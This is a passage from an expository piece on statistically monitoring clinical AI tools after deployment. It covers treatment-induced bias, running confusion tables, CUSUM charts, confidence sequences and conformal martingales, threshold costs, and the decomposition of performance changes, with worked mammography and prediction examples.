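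These objections assume that the tool helps, which is often unknown. HealthDay (2026) reports a study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, only three of which had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. The best time to withhold outputs is therefore when a hospital first introduces a tool, because it may still be uncertain whether the tool is better than usual care, and the hospital may be unable to start everywhere at once. Chislett and colleagues mention a Welsh trial of a model for predicting emergency admissions that used a "stepped wedge" design, in which every site eventually gets the tool, in random order. If a tool for a fast and deadly condition is shown to help, the hospital should stop withholding its warnings and accept less certain figures.

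### Learning from patients whom staff didn't treat

Doctors don't act on every flag, and the outcomes of the patients they leave untreated are unchanged. Suppose they treat 800 of the 1,000 flagged patients and leave 200. If the 200 are typical, about 80 will have the event, which gives the correct precision of 40%. But the figure will be too low if doctors left them untreated because they looked well, and it may be too high if doctors did so because they were too frail for the treatment.

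Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when a hospital can still use untreated patients to detect a change in the tool's performance. They advise comparing patients with similar scores over time instead of tracking an overall figure such as AUROC, because untreated patients mostly have low scores and the mix of scores changes as doctors' trust in the tool rises or falls.

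This works under either of two assumptions. One is that, among patients with the same score and other recorded characteristics, doctors' decisions are unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The other is that doctors may use information that isn't in the record, but the resulting bias stays constant. For example, patients with a score of 40% might have a true risk of 40%, while those doctors leave untreated have a risk of 30%. If the untreated patients' rate later rises to 36%, the hospital can infer that the whole group's risk has risen by six points, even without knowing that the gap is ten points.

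Too much trust in the tool can undermine this method. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. When the true risk changed most among high-risk patients, detecting the change took much longer, because hardly any of those patients went untreated. Trust made little difference when the change was just as large among low-risk patients.

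Another test of the method used past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco and a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. Patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated, and the method monitored the rest. It raised an alarm in late 2020 and estimated that the change had begun around May. A change is plausible because the pandemic had altered which patients had surgery and the department had changed how it gave the drugs. But nobody knows the true date or size of the change, so the test doesn't show how accurate the method is.

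### Correcting for treatment

A hospital can also try to correct the figures, for example with inverse-probability weighting, this time based on each patient's chance of going untreated. The weights become very large if doctors treat nearly every flagged patient, which is most likely when the tool is good.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several approaches in simulations of a tool that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Doctors could respond to a prediction by arranging a follow-up appointment. A method that ignored the effect of these appointments was the fastest to detect a decline in performance across all patients, partly because the appointments had already lowered the tool's apparent precision, but it was among the slowest in some other tests.

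The most sensitive method that accounted for treatment tested for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme. This method needs no inverse weights, but its alarms are harder to interpret than a fall in precision. Assigning appointments at random, with known probabilities, sped up detection only in some cases.

These methods detect a change but don't give the tool's current sensitivity or precision. Ansari and colleagues try to estimate those directly, by working out how many events the tool has prevented and adding them back. They split the calculation into how much the tool changed treatment and how much treatment changes outcomes:

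effect of the tool on the event rate = (treatment effect × share treated now) − (treatment effect × share treated before)

The treatment effect is the average change in risk among the patients who receive the treatment, and it can differ between the two periods. Suppose doctors treated 200 of every 10,000 patients before the tool arrived and now treat 1,000, and that treatment prevents 25 events per 100 treated patients in both periods. The effect of the tool is (−0.25 × 0.10) − (−0.25 × 0.02) = −0.02, or 200 events prevented among 10,000 patients. The corrected figures are:

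- precision = observed precision − effect / share flagged = 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10 = 40%
- sensitivity = 1 − unflagged events / (observed events + prevented events) = 1 − 100 / (300 + 200) = 80%

A similar formula corrects specificity. Ansari and colleagues assume that the tool changes treatment only through its flags, so the outcomes of unflagged patients need no correction. This assumption may not hold if doctors find the absence of a flag reassuring, as the mammogram readers in Alberdi's experiments seem to have done.

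Ansari and colleagues tested the formulas on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. They ran the simulation 100 times in four scenarios, gradually increasing the clinicians' response to flags. In the simplest scenario, the treatment was new and was introduced with the tool. In the most complicated, the treatment already existed and something else, such as a new blood test, was also making clinicians use it more. When the probability of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the uncorrected precision by about 65%, enough to make a precision of 40% look like 14%. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, although precision was unstable at thresholds so high that the tool flagged very few patients.

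The simulation made the method's task easier in one important respect. The simulated clinicians had private information about their patients' risk, but Ansari and colleagues gave it no weight in treatment decisions. Real doctors do treat patients because they look ill in ways that no database records, which makes it hard to estimate the treatment's effect.

If the hospital thought that treatment prevented 15 events per 100 patients when it actually prevented 25, it would add back 120 events instead of 200 and estimate precision at 32%. Ansari and colleagues point out that the error would nearly vanish if the tool changed who got a scarce treatment, such as an intensive care bed, but not how many people did. This holds only if the estimated treatment effect is wrong by the same amount before and after the tool's introduction, which is doubtful if different patients are now getting the beds.

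The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so it couldn't yet monitor a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes. Its great advantage is that nobody has to withhold a warning. A hospital with data from an old hold-out set or a silent run could check the corrected figures against that data before relying on them.

### Accuracy, decisions and benefit

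People often use one record to answer three different questions, each of which needs its own comparison.

| Question | What to compare | Answer in the hold-out example |
|---|---|---|
| Was the AI right? | Hidden outputs with what happened | 40 of 100 flags were right |
| Was the user right with its help? | Decisions made with and without the output | Unknown, because the table contains no decisions |
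| Did using it improve outcomes? | All patients with the output shown and all with it hidden | 3% had the event instead of 5% |

An accurate warning does no good if doctors ignore it or have no effective treatment. A tool that flagged patients at random could still improve outcomes if it prompted doctors to use a neglected treatment that helps nearly everyone. *AI as an intervention* therefore argues that developers should aim for better patient outcomes from the start, and treat silent trials as preparation for randomised ones.

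The hardest of these questions to answer from ordinary logs is whether the AI helps its users decide correctly. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* suggests that hospitals can record how often staff accept or override the AI's outputs once they can see them. But a high acceptance rate could mean either that the AI is good or that staff accept its outputs without thinking.

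*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release each arrested person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. In a random selection of cases, the judge saw a recommendation from a risk-scoring formula. Because of the selective labels problem, the judge's error rates with and without the formula are unknown, but the difference between them can still be calculated.

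Suppose there are 1,000 cases with the recommendation and 1,000 without. Without it, the judge releases 750 people on a promise to return, of whom 600 return and 150 don't. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 585 return and 135 don't. Because the recommendation was given in randomly chosen cases, both sets should contain about the same number of people who would return if released. The recommendation has therefore led to 15 fewer mistaken releases and 15 more mistaken demands for bail, leaving the total number of errors unchanged.

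The real trial had a similar result. In about 1,900 cases, the judge agreed with the formula 75.5% of the time after seeing its recommendation and 69.9% of the time without it, but made no fewer errors. The formula would have done worse on its own, mainly by requiring bail from people who didn't need it. These results measure only whether the judge correctly predicted how people would behave if released, not whether requiring bail from the right people did any good.

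## Turning the record into running figures and alarms

In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) described an approach to statistics he called prequential, which judges a method by how well it predicts each outcome before the outcome is known. In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk (1999) state the principle behind this approach, which is that any test of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed, not on the strategy that produced the forecasts.

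The principle suits a system biography because each output is final before its outcome is known. The clinic can score a tool without knowing how it works, and can keep scoring it when the version changes. However, two tools with identical records get identical scores, even if one is about to fail on a kind of case that appears in neither record.

### Three running confusion tables

A confusion table that covers a tool's whole life is slow to show a change, so the clinic may want to give recent entries more weight. Prati and de Faria work with a confusion table that changes over time. Let E(*t*) be a small table with a 1 in the box where entry *t* belongs and 0 in the other three. The running table C(*t*) can then follow any of these rules:

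- whole history: C(*t*) = C(*t* − 1) + E(*t*)
- sliding window of *W* entries: C(*t*) = C(*t* − 1) + E(*t*) − E(*t* − *W*)
- exponential fading: C(*t*) = α × C(*t* − 1) + E(*t*), where α is a number slightly below 1

The window drops the oldest entry whenever a new one arrives. Fading instead shrinks all the old counts a little each time, without dropping any entry.

Suppose a tool catches ten cancers in a row, and then a faulty update makes it miss every one after that. The table shows its running sensitivity, with a window of five cancers and α = 0.8.

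| Cancers since the update | Whole history | Window of 5 | Fading, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 80% | 78% |
| 2 | 83% | 60% | 61% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 48% |
| 5 | 67% | 0% | 30% |

Five cancers after the version change, the window contains no results from the old version. With fading, the old version's share of the figure halves about every three cancers. Sensitivity calculated over the whole history is still 67%, even though the tool now detects no cancers.

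A figure that reacts quickly also fluctuates more. Prati and de Faria show that fading gives about as steady a figure as a window of (1 + α) / (1 − α) entries, which is nine for α = 0.8 and 99 for α = 0.98. A clinic with a complete record can recalculate the figure under all three rules, so it doesn't have to choose one.

In this example, only cancers moved the window along. If every case moves it, a window can easily contain no cancers, making sensitivity 0/0. At a prevalence of 1%, a window of 100 cases has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none. The window needs about 300 cases to bring that chance below 5%, and more if recent outcomes are still pending. Some software reports 0/0 as zero, which on a chart looks as if the system missed every cancer. Windows with no rare cases are far more common when those cases arrive in bursts. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, the usual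 formula predicted that fewer than 1% of windows would have none, but 58% did.

They address a related problem by reducing the weight of older cases in the sensitivity figure only when a new positive case arrives, and in the specificity figure only when a new negative case arrives. Otherwise, a past month with many cancers keeps dominating the sensitivity figure after cancers have become rare.

### How little a month may say

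A clinic that sees 1,000 cases a month at a prevalence of 1% gets about ten cancers. Suppose the tool catches nine of them. The sensitivity is 90%, but a tool with a true sensitivity of 70% could easily have had such a month. A standard 95% interval, known as Wilson's, for *x* successes in *n* cases is:

[*x* + z²/2 ± z × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + z²/4)] / (*n* + z²), with z = 1.96

If the tool detects nine of the ten women with the disease, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%. The estimate of specificity is much more precise because the same month includes 990 healthy women. If the tool clears 940 of them, the interval is 93% to 96%.

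To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, the clinic needs roughly 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 138 cancers. At ten a month, collecting them takes almost 14 months, and the supplier may well have changed the version by then.

Estimates for subgroups are even less certain. If a fifth of the women are under 50 and cancer is equally common among them, the clinic records two cancers a month in this group. If the AI catches both, the interval for its sensitivity is 34% to 100%. After a full year, catching 21 out of 24 gives 69% to 96%, so the clinic still couldn't tell an excellent tool from a mediocre one for these women. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, required at least 383 chest X-rays in each subgroup in a trial of a monitoring system at two British hospital trusts. That is roughly enough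 to estimate any proportion of all X-rays, such as the share that the AI flags, to within five percentage points. Estimating sensitivity as precisely could take up to 383 patients with the disease.

In Prati and de Faria's simulations, their detector detected a 20-point fall in sensitivity in 19% of runs when about 25 positive cases followed the fall, and in 85% of runs when about 250 did. Prevalence hardly affected its detection of a 20-point fall in specificity.

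### Tracking calibration

If the tool states probabilities, the clinic can compare the number of cancers it should expect from them with the number it finds. Let *p* be the stated probability for a case, and let *x* be 1 if the case turns out to be cancer and 0 if not. Dawid and Vovk give this running score:

z = sum of (*x* − *p*) / √(sum of *p*(1 − *p*))

If the probabilities are good, z behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond 2 or −2 is suspicious.

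The clinic should also calculate z separately for different bands of probability, because overestimates in one band can cancel out underestimates in another. Suppose the tool gives 100 women a 10% chance of cancer and another 100 a 30% chance, and each group turns out to contain 20 cancers. The expected total was 40 and the actual total was 40, so the overall z is zero. But z is (20 − 10) / √9 = 3.3 in the first group and (20 − 30) / √21 = −2.2 in the second. The tool is classing one group as lower risk than the other when both have the same risk.

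Dawid and Vovk allow any selection of cases made by a rule that doesn't use the outcomes of those cases. The bands qualify, as would "women under 50" or "films from X-ray machine 2", but "cases that the doctors found surprising" would not, because the surprise depends on the outcome. Dawid and Vovk also suggest choosing a large number in advance and calculating z only once the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) passes it. The time of the test then depends only on the forecasts, so nobody can pick a moment when the figures happen to look good or bad.

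### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Most clinics will want to test more than once. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. If the clinic runs an independent test every month for two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%.

Testing each month at the 0.05 / 24 level, about 0.2%, would bring the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%. But the clinic would have to decide in advance how long to monitor, and each test would have very little power to detect a real change. Because each month would be tested separately, six slightly bad months in a row might never raise an alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that watching many features at once multiplies false alarms in the same way, as does watching many subgroups.

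Updating a figure after every case means hundreds of overlapping checks. Prati and de Faria tried a threshold that a single check should exceed by chance about 0.3% of the time. When nothing changed, it gave a false alarm in 8% to 68% of runs, depending on how fast the old counts faded. They then simulated many unchanging streams and raised the threshold until only 5% of runs had a false alarm. The threshold needed depended on the length of the run. In one setting it was 12.0 for 1,000 cases and 20.8 for 3,000.

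Even this can fail on real data. Prati and de Faria set thresholds on shuffled records of electricity prices and airline delays. When they replayed the records in an order closer to the original, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to between 68% and 99%, because real conditions change all the time. A clinic should therefore set its thresholds on a stretch of its own record, in the original order, if the record is long enough.

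### The cumulative sum chart

Factories faced the same problem decades ago, and the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, was E. S. Page's solution. It adds up the evidence for a change, case by case, and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative:

S(*t*) = max(0, S(*t* − 1) + w(*t*))

The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold *h*. The weight w(*t*) is the logarithm of how much more likely the latest result would be after the change than before it. Suppose a tool normally gets 5% of cases wrong and the clinic wants to know if this rises to 10%. The weights are:

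- for an error: log(0.10 / 0.05) = +0.693
- for a correct output: log(0.90 / 0.95) = −0.054

One error therefore counts for about as much as 13 correct outputs, so the clinic can add 13 points for each error and subtract 1 for each correct output. If the errors fall on cases 5, 12, 14 and 30, the chart is at 13 after case 5 and falls to 7 by case 11. It rises to 20 at case 12 and 32 at case 14, falls to 17 by case 29, and rises to 30 at case 30.

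At an error rate of 5%, 20 cases typically add 13 points to the chart and subtract 19, so it keeps returning to zero. At 10%, 20 cases typically add 26 points and subtract 18, so the chart climbs. The table gives the exact averages for this chart, assuming the cases are independent.

| Threshold (points) | Average cases until a false alarm, at 5% errors | Average cases until the alarm, at 10% errors |
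|---|---|---|
| 50 | 828 | 94 |
| 75 | 3,570 | 155 |
| 100 | 13,700 | 217 |
| 125 | 50,800 | 279 |

Raising the threshold by 25 points makes false alarms roughly four times rarer but delays a true alarm by only about 62 cases. With 1,000 cases a month and a threshold of 100, the clinic would have a false alarm about every 14 months and would notice the change within about a week of the outcomes arriving. But only cancers count towards sensitivity. If the share of cancers missed rose from 5% to 10%, an alarm with a threshold of 75 would take an average of 155 cancers, or more than 15 months, to go off.

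According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM has nearly the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change of any method with the same average time to a false alarm, provided that false alarms are rare. Moustakides later proved that no such method has a shorter delay, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). But these proofs assume that the error rates before and after the change are known. If errors rose only to 7%, the chart above with a threshold of 75 would take more than 500 cases to raise an alarm.

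The clinic also has to know the tool's normal error rate, so the chart has to start with a period when the tool is working properly. If the tool is already failing when the chart begins, the clinic will compare later results with the error rate of a failing tool.

Some months bring harder cases, so a risk-adjusted CUSUM replaces the fixed 5% with the chance of an error on each case. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that statisticians have applied related tests to deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol and deaths among patients of the murderer Harold Shipman. It proposes using such methods on AI systems that grade other AI systems, by charting how often clinicians disagree with the grader in audited cases.

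Luis and colleagues used risk-adjusted charts on two commercial chest X-ray tools. They set the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a tool would report a given finding, after adjusting for the patient's age and sex. There is no simple formula for the threshold when each case has its own risk, so they simulated 5,000 runs with no change and chose a threshold that about 5% of the runs crossed. That 5% applies to each chart, so a hospital with 20 charts should expect about one false signal. The charts tracked how often the tools reported each finding and did not measure whether the reports were correct. The study has results for only one of the two trusts, because the raw data were kept for 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late.

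### Intervals that stay valid however often someone looks

A CUSUM chart gives an alarm but not an estimate. The clinic may also want an interval for the tool's sensitivity that it can check after every cancer, stopping whenever it likes. A confidence sequence allows this. It is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however long the series runs. The Wilson interval isn't suitable because its 95% guarantee is for a single look. Solozobov mentions confidence sequences as a possible tool for monitoring under uncertainty.

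There is a simple one for proportions. After *x* successes in *n* cases, the interval contains every value *p* for which:

(*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *x*) × *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*) > 0.05

C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* cases out of *n*, and everything after (*n* + 1) is the binomial probability, which a spreadsheet can calculate. With nine cancers caught out of ten, a sensitivity of 50% gives 11 × 10 × 0.5^10 = 0.107, so 50% stays in the interval. A sensitivity of 40% gives 0.017, so the clinic can rule out 40%.

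| Cancers caught | Wilson interval, for one look | Confidence sequence, for any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | 45% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 77% to 97% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% | 85% to 94% |

A bet shows why this works. Suppose someone claims that the tool's sensitivity is 50%. A gambler who disagrees starts with £1 and bets on whether the tool will detect each cancer, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the betting lasts (Ville's inequality, 1939). So if the gambler reaches £20, the claim is probably false. The formula above gives the fortune of a gambler who spreads the first £1 evenly over every possible sensitivity. It excludes each claimed value against which that gambler has reached £20.

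Dawid and Vovk discuss the same kind of bet. They suggest measuring how badly the forecasts fit the outcomes by dividing 1 by the largest fortune the gambler has reached. A largest fortune of £20 gives 0.05.

The clinic could raise an alarm when the whole interval falls below an agreed minimum, such as 80%. This works well for identifying a tool that was never good enough. It is a poor way to notice that a good tool has become worse, because the formula assumes a constant sensitivity and years of good results will hide a recent fall.

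In the earlier example, the gambler bets on an error rate of 10% against a claim of 5%, doubling their money on each error and losing about 5% of it on each correct output. The logarithm of their fortune is therefore a CUSUM chart without the rule that it can't go below zero. After 1,000 cases at the normal error rate, the gambler has almost nothing left. If errors then rise to 10%, it takes about 950 more cases to reach £20. A CUSUM chart doesn't carry past losses below zero forward, so it needs a couple of hundred cases at most on average to detect the rise, but it is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

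### Betting that something has changed

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an AI system's errors without assuming a normal error rate. For each new case, it calculates the share of a set of earlier cases on which the system made a larger error. This share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 if nothing has changed, but tends to be small if the system has become worse.

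A gambler can bet on small shares by multiplying their fortune by 1.5 minus the share. A share of 0.1 turns £1 into £1.40, and a share of 0.9 turns it into 60p. When nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair and Ville's inequality applies. If the gambler starts with £1 and the alarm is set at £100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The gambler's fortune is called a conformal test martingale, because "martingale" is the mathematical name for a fortune in a fair game. The real method also bets on large shares and moves money between strategies as it goes.

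This bet can also win when the change is harmless. If a hospital starts seeing younger patients, whose illnesses are easier to predict, the errors get smaller and the shares stop being evenly spread. Prinster and colleagues therefore give more weight to the earlier cases that resemble the new ones. When they introduced a harmless change in the mix of people in medical spending data, the unweighted method raised an alarm, but the weighted one adapted and didn't. In other tests, the weighted method raised an alarm too when they made the change in the mix extreme enough.

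They compared their method with an earlier sequential test on harmful changes in the relation between features and outcomes. The earlier test directly tracks how often the true value falls outside the system's predicted range. Both had a false-alarm limit of 1%. The figures are average delays, measured in cases, over 200 runs.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Unweighted martingale | Earlier sequential test |
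|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weights therefore made no difference to speed, but they prevented false alarms. Prinster and colleagues also tried a version that effectively starts a new gambler at every case and raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined winnings are large enough. Its delays were a little shorter, at 102 to 156 cases, but it guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20,000 cases apart on average.

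Every case in these tests had an immediate outcome on a numerical scale, which gives more information than a yes or no. A clinic waiting for a few cancers a month would need much longer.

### Delays and false alarms in medical tests

FDA researchers tested CUSUM on AI for mammograms in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024). They ran a prize-winning cancer detector on 100 mammogram exams of healthy women per simulated day. On day 61, they started filtering noise out of the images, as a hospital might. Specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. They also simulated a change that was smaller relative to the day-to-day variation, a fall in a performance measure from 0.86 to 0.83. Thresholds are in standard deviations of the daily figure.

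| Change | Threshold | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, 83.7% to 87.6% | 4 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| Specificity, 83.7% to 87.6% | 5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| Simulated fall, 0.86 to 0.83 | 4 | 26.5 days | 404 days |
| Simulated fall, 0.86 to 0.83 | 5 | 37.2 days | 1,251 days |

The first change was about 1.5 times the daily standard deviation and the second only 0.6 times, which is why the second took much longer to find. The mammogram test was easy in other ways. The researchers monitored specificity because the data contained too few cancers to monitor sensitivity, and they knew at once that every woman was healthy.

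A clinic could avoid that last problem by charting the share of all women that the tool clears, which needs no outcomes. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* and detected a change of 1.5 standard deviations within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. But this share also changes when cancer becomes more common and, like other proxies, can miss concept drift.

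*KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models for unfairness between groups of patients, tested CUSUM on models for 16 diseases, in 48 runs with windows of 1,200. At the lowest of three thresholds, the chart found 41 of the 48 changes, usually in the first window, but gave a false alarm about every ten windows. At the highest, it found 38, with a typical delay of two windows, and false alarms were 52 windows apart. Average delays can mislead when quoted alone because they leave out changes the chart never found, such as the seven it missed even at the lowest threshold.

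### Choosing a threshold

The usual approach is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and then find the chart with the shortest delay, as *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes for hospitals. Prathapan presented an FDA tool called AIM-CU that takes an acceptable false-alarm rate, calculates the settings for the chart and estimates the delay. This leaves open what rate is acceptable, which depends on the consequences of false alarms and delays.

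Suppose a false alarm costs *F*, and each case handled between a real change and the alarm costs *L* more than it should. With a threshold *h*, let A(*h*) be the average number of cases between false alarms and D(*h*) the average delay. If real changes happen about once every *T* cases, then:

cost per case = *F* / A(*h*) + *L* × D(*h*) / *T*

The clinic should choose the threshold that minimises this. For the tool whose error rate rises from 5% to 10%, suppose that investigating a false alarm costs £2,000, an error costs £500, and a real change happens once every 20,000 cases. After a change there are five extra errors per 100 cases, so *L* is £25 per case. The table gives costs per 20,000 cases.

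| Threshold (points) | False alarms | Late detection | Total | Total if an error costs £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £48,300 | £2,400 | £50,700 | £71,900 |
| 75 | £11,200 | £3,900 | £15,100 | £49,900 |
| 100 | £2,900 | £5,400 | £8,300 | £57,200 |
| 125 | £800 | £7,000 | £7,800 | £70,600 |

Of these four thresholds, 125 is the cheapest if an error costs £500, and 75 if it costs £5,000. The clinic will have only a rough idea of these costs, and an even rougher one of how often real changes happen. But a moderate mistake doesn't matter much. In the £500 column, a threshold of 100 costs only £500 more than 125.

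False alarms take up staff time, and Solozobov warns that they also wear down trust in the monitoring and can lead to needless retraining. After several false alarms, staff may ignore a true one. Any estimate of the harm from false alarms should include all of these effects.

The clinic can also make alarms cheaper to check. If someone began each investigation by reading the latest 20 errors, and this was enough to dismiss most false alarms, *F* might fall from £2,000 to £200. With errors costing £500 each, the best of the four thresholds would then be 75 instead of 125. The clinic would have many more false alarms, but it would find a real change after about 155 cases instead of 279.

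## Finding out why the figures changed

An alarm shows that a figure has changed but not why, and often nothing is wrong with the tool. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the share of patients with the disease falls from 10% to 2%, perhaps because the clinic has started seeing people without symptoms. The table gives the results per 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Precision |
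|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90 / 135 = 67% |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 18 / 67 = 27% |

As in the earlier screening example, the tool is no worse than before, but the clinic might want a higher threshold because most flags are now wrong.

Both examples assume that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when prevalence falls, but they often change. Many diseases lie on a scale of severity, and a healthier population tends to have milder cases, which are easier to miss. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models this by moving a whole population along that scale while keeping the cut-off for disease fixed. In this model, sensitivity falls and specificity rises as prevalence falls, with variation of 30% in both.

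### Causes and the traces they leave

| What changed | Example | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The clinic starts seeing people without symptoms | Precision changes, while sensitivity and specificity stay roughly the same |
| Case mix | More women with dense breasts attend | Overall figures change, but the figures within each group of women don't |
| Relation between features and truth | A new treatment alters how harmless tissue looks | Among cases with similar scores, a different share turn out to be positive |
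| Input equipment | One site replaces its X-ray machine | Scores shift on one date, and only for films from that site |
| Labelling practice | Pathologists adopt a new definition of cancer | The share of positive labels jumps on one date, while scores stay the same |
| User behaviour | Readers start to dismiss more of the tool's marks | Decisions change while scores stay the same, and fewer marks lead to a biopsy |
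| Version | The supplier updates the model | The same stored films get different scores |

Some of these traces are hard to tell apart. For example, a new definition of cancer and a real change in the disease both alter the share of positives at a given score. Labelling some cases under both the old and new definitions, as described earlier, can distinguish the two.

Several causes can also act at once. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI silently at 12 London screening sites, with a threshold based on data from about eight years earlier. In roughly the first two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers changed the threshold, and the AI's rates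 fell to 6.7% and 10%.

Kelly and colleagues suspect that the figures changed because of newer X-ray machines, human readers who had become more specific, and differences in case mix. The best evidence concerns the machines. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model. Sites with the newer machine may also have seen different women, so this comparison doesn't prove that the machine caused the difference.

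### Standardising to a fixed case mix

To find out whether case mix explains a change, the clinic can calculate what the figure would have been if the mix had stayed the same. Statisticians call this standardisation:

standardised sensitivity = sum over groups of (group's share of cancers in the reference year × sensitivity in that group now)

Suppose the clinic divides its cancers into those in dense breasts, which are harder to see on a mammogram, and the rest.

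| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in dense breasts | 28 of 40 (70%) | 49 of 70 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Found in other breasts | 54 of 60 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Overall sensitivity | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| Sensitivity with year 1's mix | 82% | 82% | 75% |

In year 2, overall sensitivity falls by six points only because more of the cancers are in dense breasts. In year 3, the tool finds a smaller share of cancers in both groups, but overall sensitivity rises to its highest level yet because fewer of the cancers are in dense breasts.

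The standardised figure for year 3 is also much less certain. Ten cancers in dense breasts determine 40% of it, so its standard error is about seven percentage points, compared with less than four for the overall figure. The apparent decline could be due to chance. If there had been no cancers in dense breasts in year 3, the clinic couldn't have calculated the standardised figure.

Economists use a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to estimate how much of a pay gap comes from differences between workers and how much from different pay for similar workers. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects this method with attempts to explain why an AI system does worse in one place than another.

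### Splitting a change into parts

Prati and de Faria split a change in a figure such as precision into a part due to prevalence and a part due to the tool's sensitivity and specificity. For a small change, the prevalence part of a change in precision is:

sensitivity × (1 − specificity) / (share of cases flagged)² × change in prevalence

Halfway between the two prevalences in the opening example, 6% of patients have the disease and the tool flags 10.1%. The formula gives 0.90 × 0.05 / 0.101² × (−0.08) = −0.35, a fall of 35 points, but the real fall was 40 points. The formula treats a curve as a straight line, so it is inaccurate for large changes. Applying it to four steps of two percentage points each and adding the results gives a fall of 39.4 points.

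Prati and de Faria cut prevalence to a fifth in two real datasets and left the classifier unchanged. On these datasets, the method estimated the prevalence effect to within about 7% of its true value and attributed almost nothing to the classifier. But they had resampled the data so that nothing else changed.

The method needs care when there are more than two classes. Suppose a tool sorts films into normal, benign growth and cancer, and its false alarms for cancer are mostly benign growths. If benign growths become more common, its specificity for cancer falls even though the tool hasn't changed. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend tracking the tool's outputs separately for each true class.

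When prevalence and the tool both change, there is no unique way to divide the effect between them. Suppose prevalence falls from 10% to 2% as before, and specificity also falls from 95% to 90%. Precision drops by 51 points, from 67% to 16%.

| Change applied first | Points due to prevalence | Points due to specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 40 | 11 |
| Specificity | 34 | 17 |

The same problem arises in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which separates the effects of scanners from those of labelling protocols. A common solution is to average over the possible orders, which here gives 37 points for prevalence and 14 for specificity. This is a reasonable convention, but the clinic should also publish the range.

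### A shift in the cases or in their outcomes

Standardisation becomes impractical when cases differ in dozens of ways. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method that splits a rise in errors into the part due to a change in the mix of cases and the part due to a change in outcomes for the same kinds of case. It can compare outcomes only for kinds of case that occur both before and after the change. To find these, the method uses a second model, trained to predict which period each case came from, and gives the most weight to cases that could plausibly belong to either.

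Suppose there are just three kinds of case.

| Kind | Share before | Errors before | Share after | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 0% | – |
| B | 50% | 20% | 50% | 26% |
| C | 0% | – | 50% | 40% |

The overall error rate rises from 15% to 33%. Only B occurs in both periods, so the method divides the 18 points as follows:

- 20 − 15 = 5 points, because the easy A cases have gone and left the harder B cases
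- 26 − 20 = 6 points, because errors on the same kind of case have become more common
- 33 − 26 = 7 points, because of the unfamiliar C cases

Nobody can tell whether the tool would have done better on C cases a year earlier.

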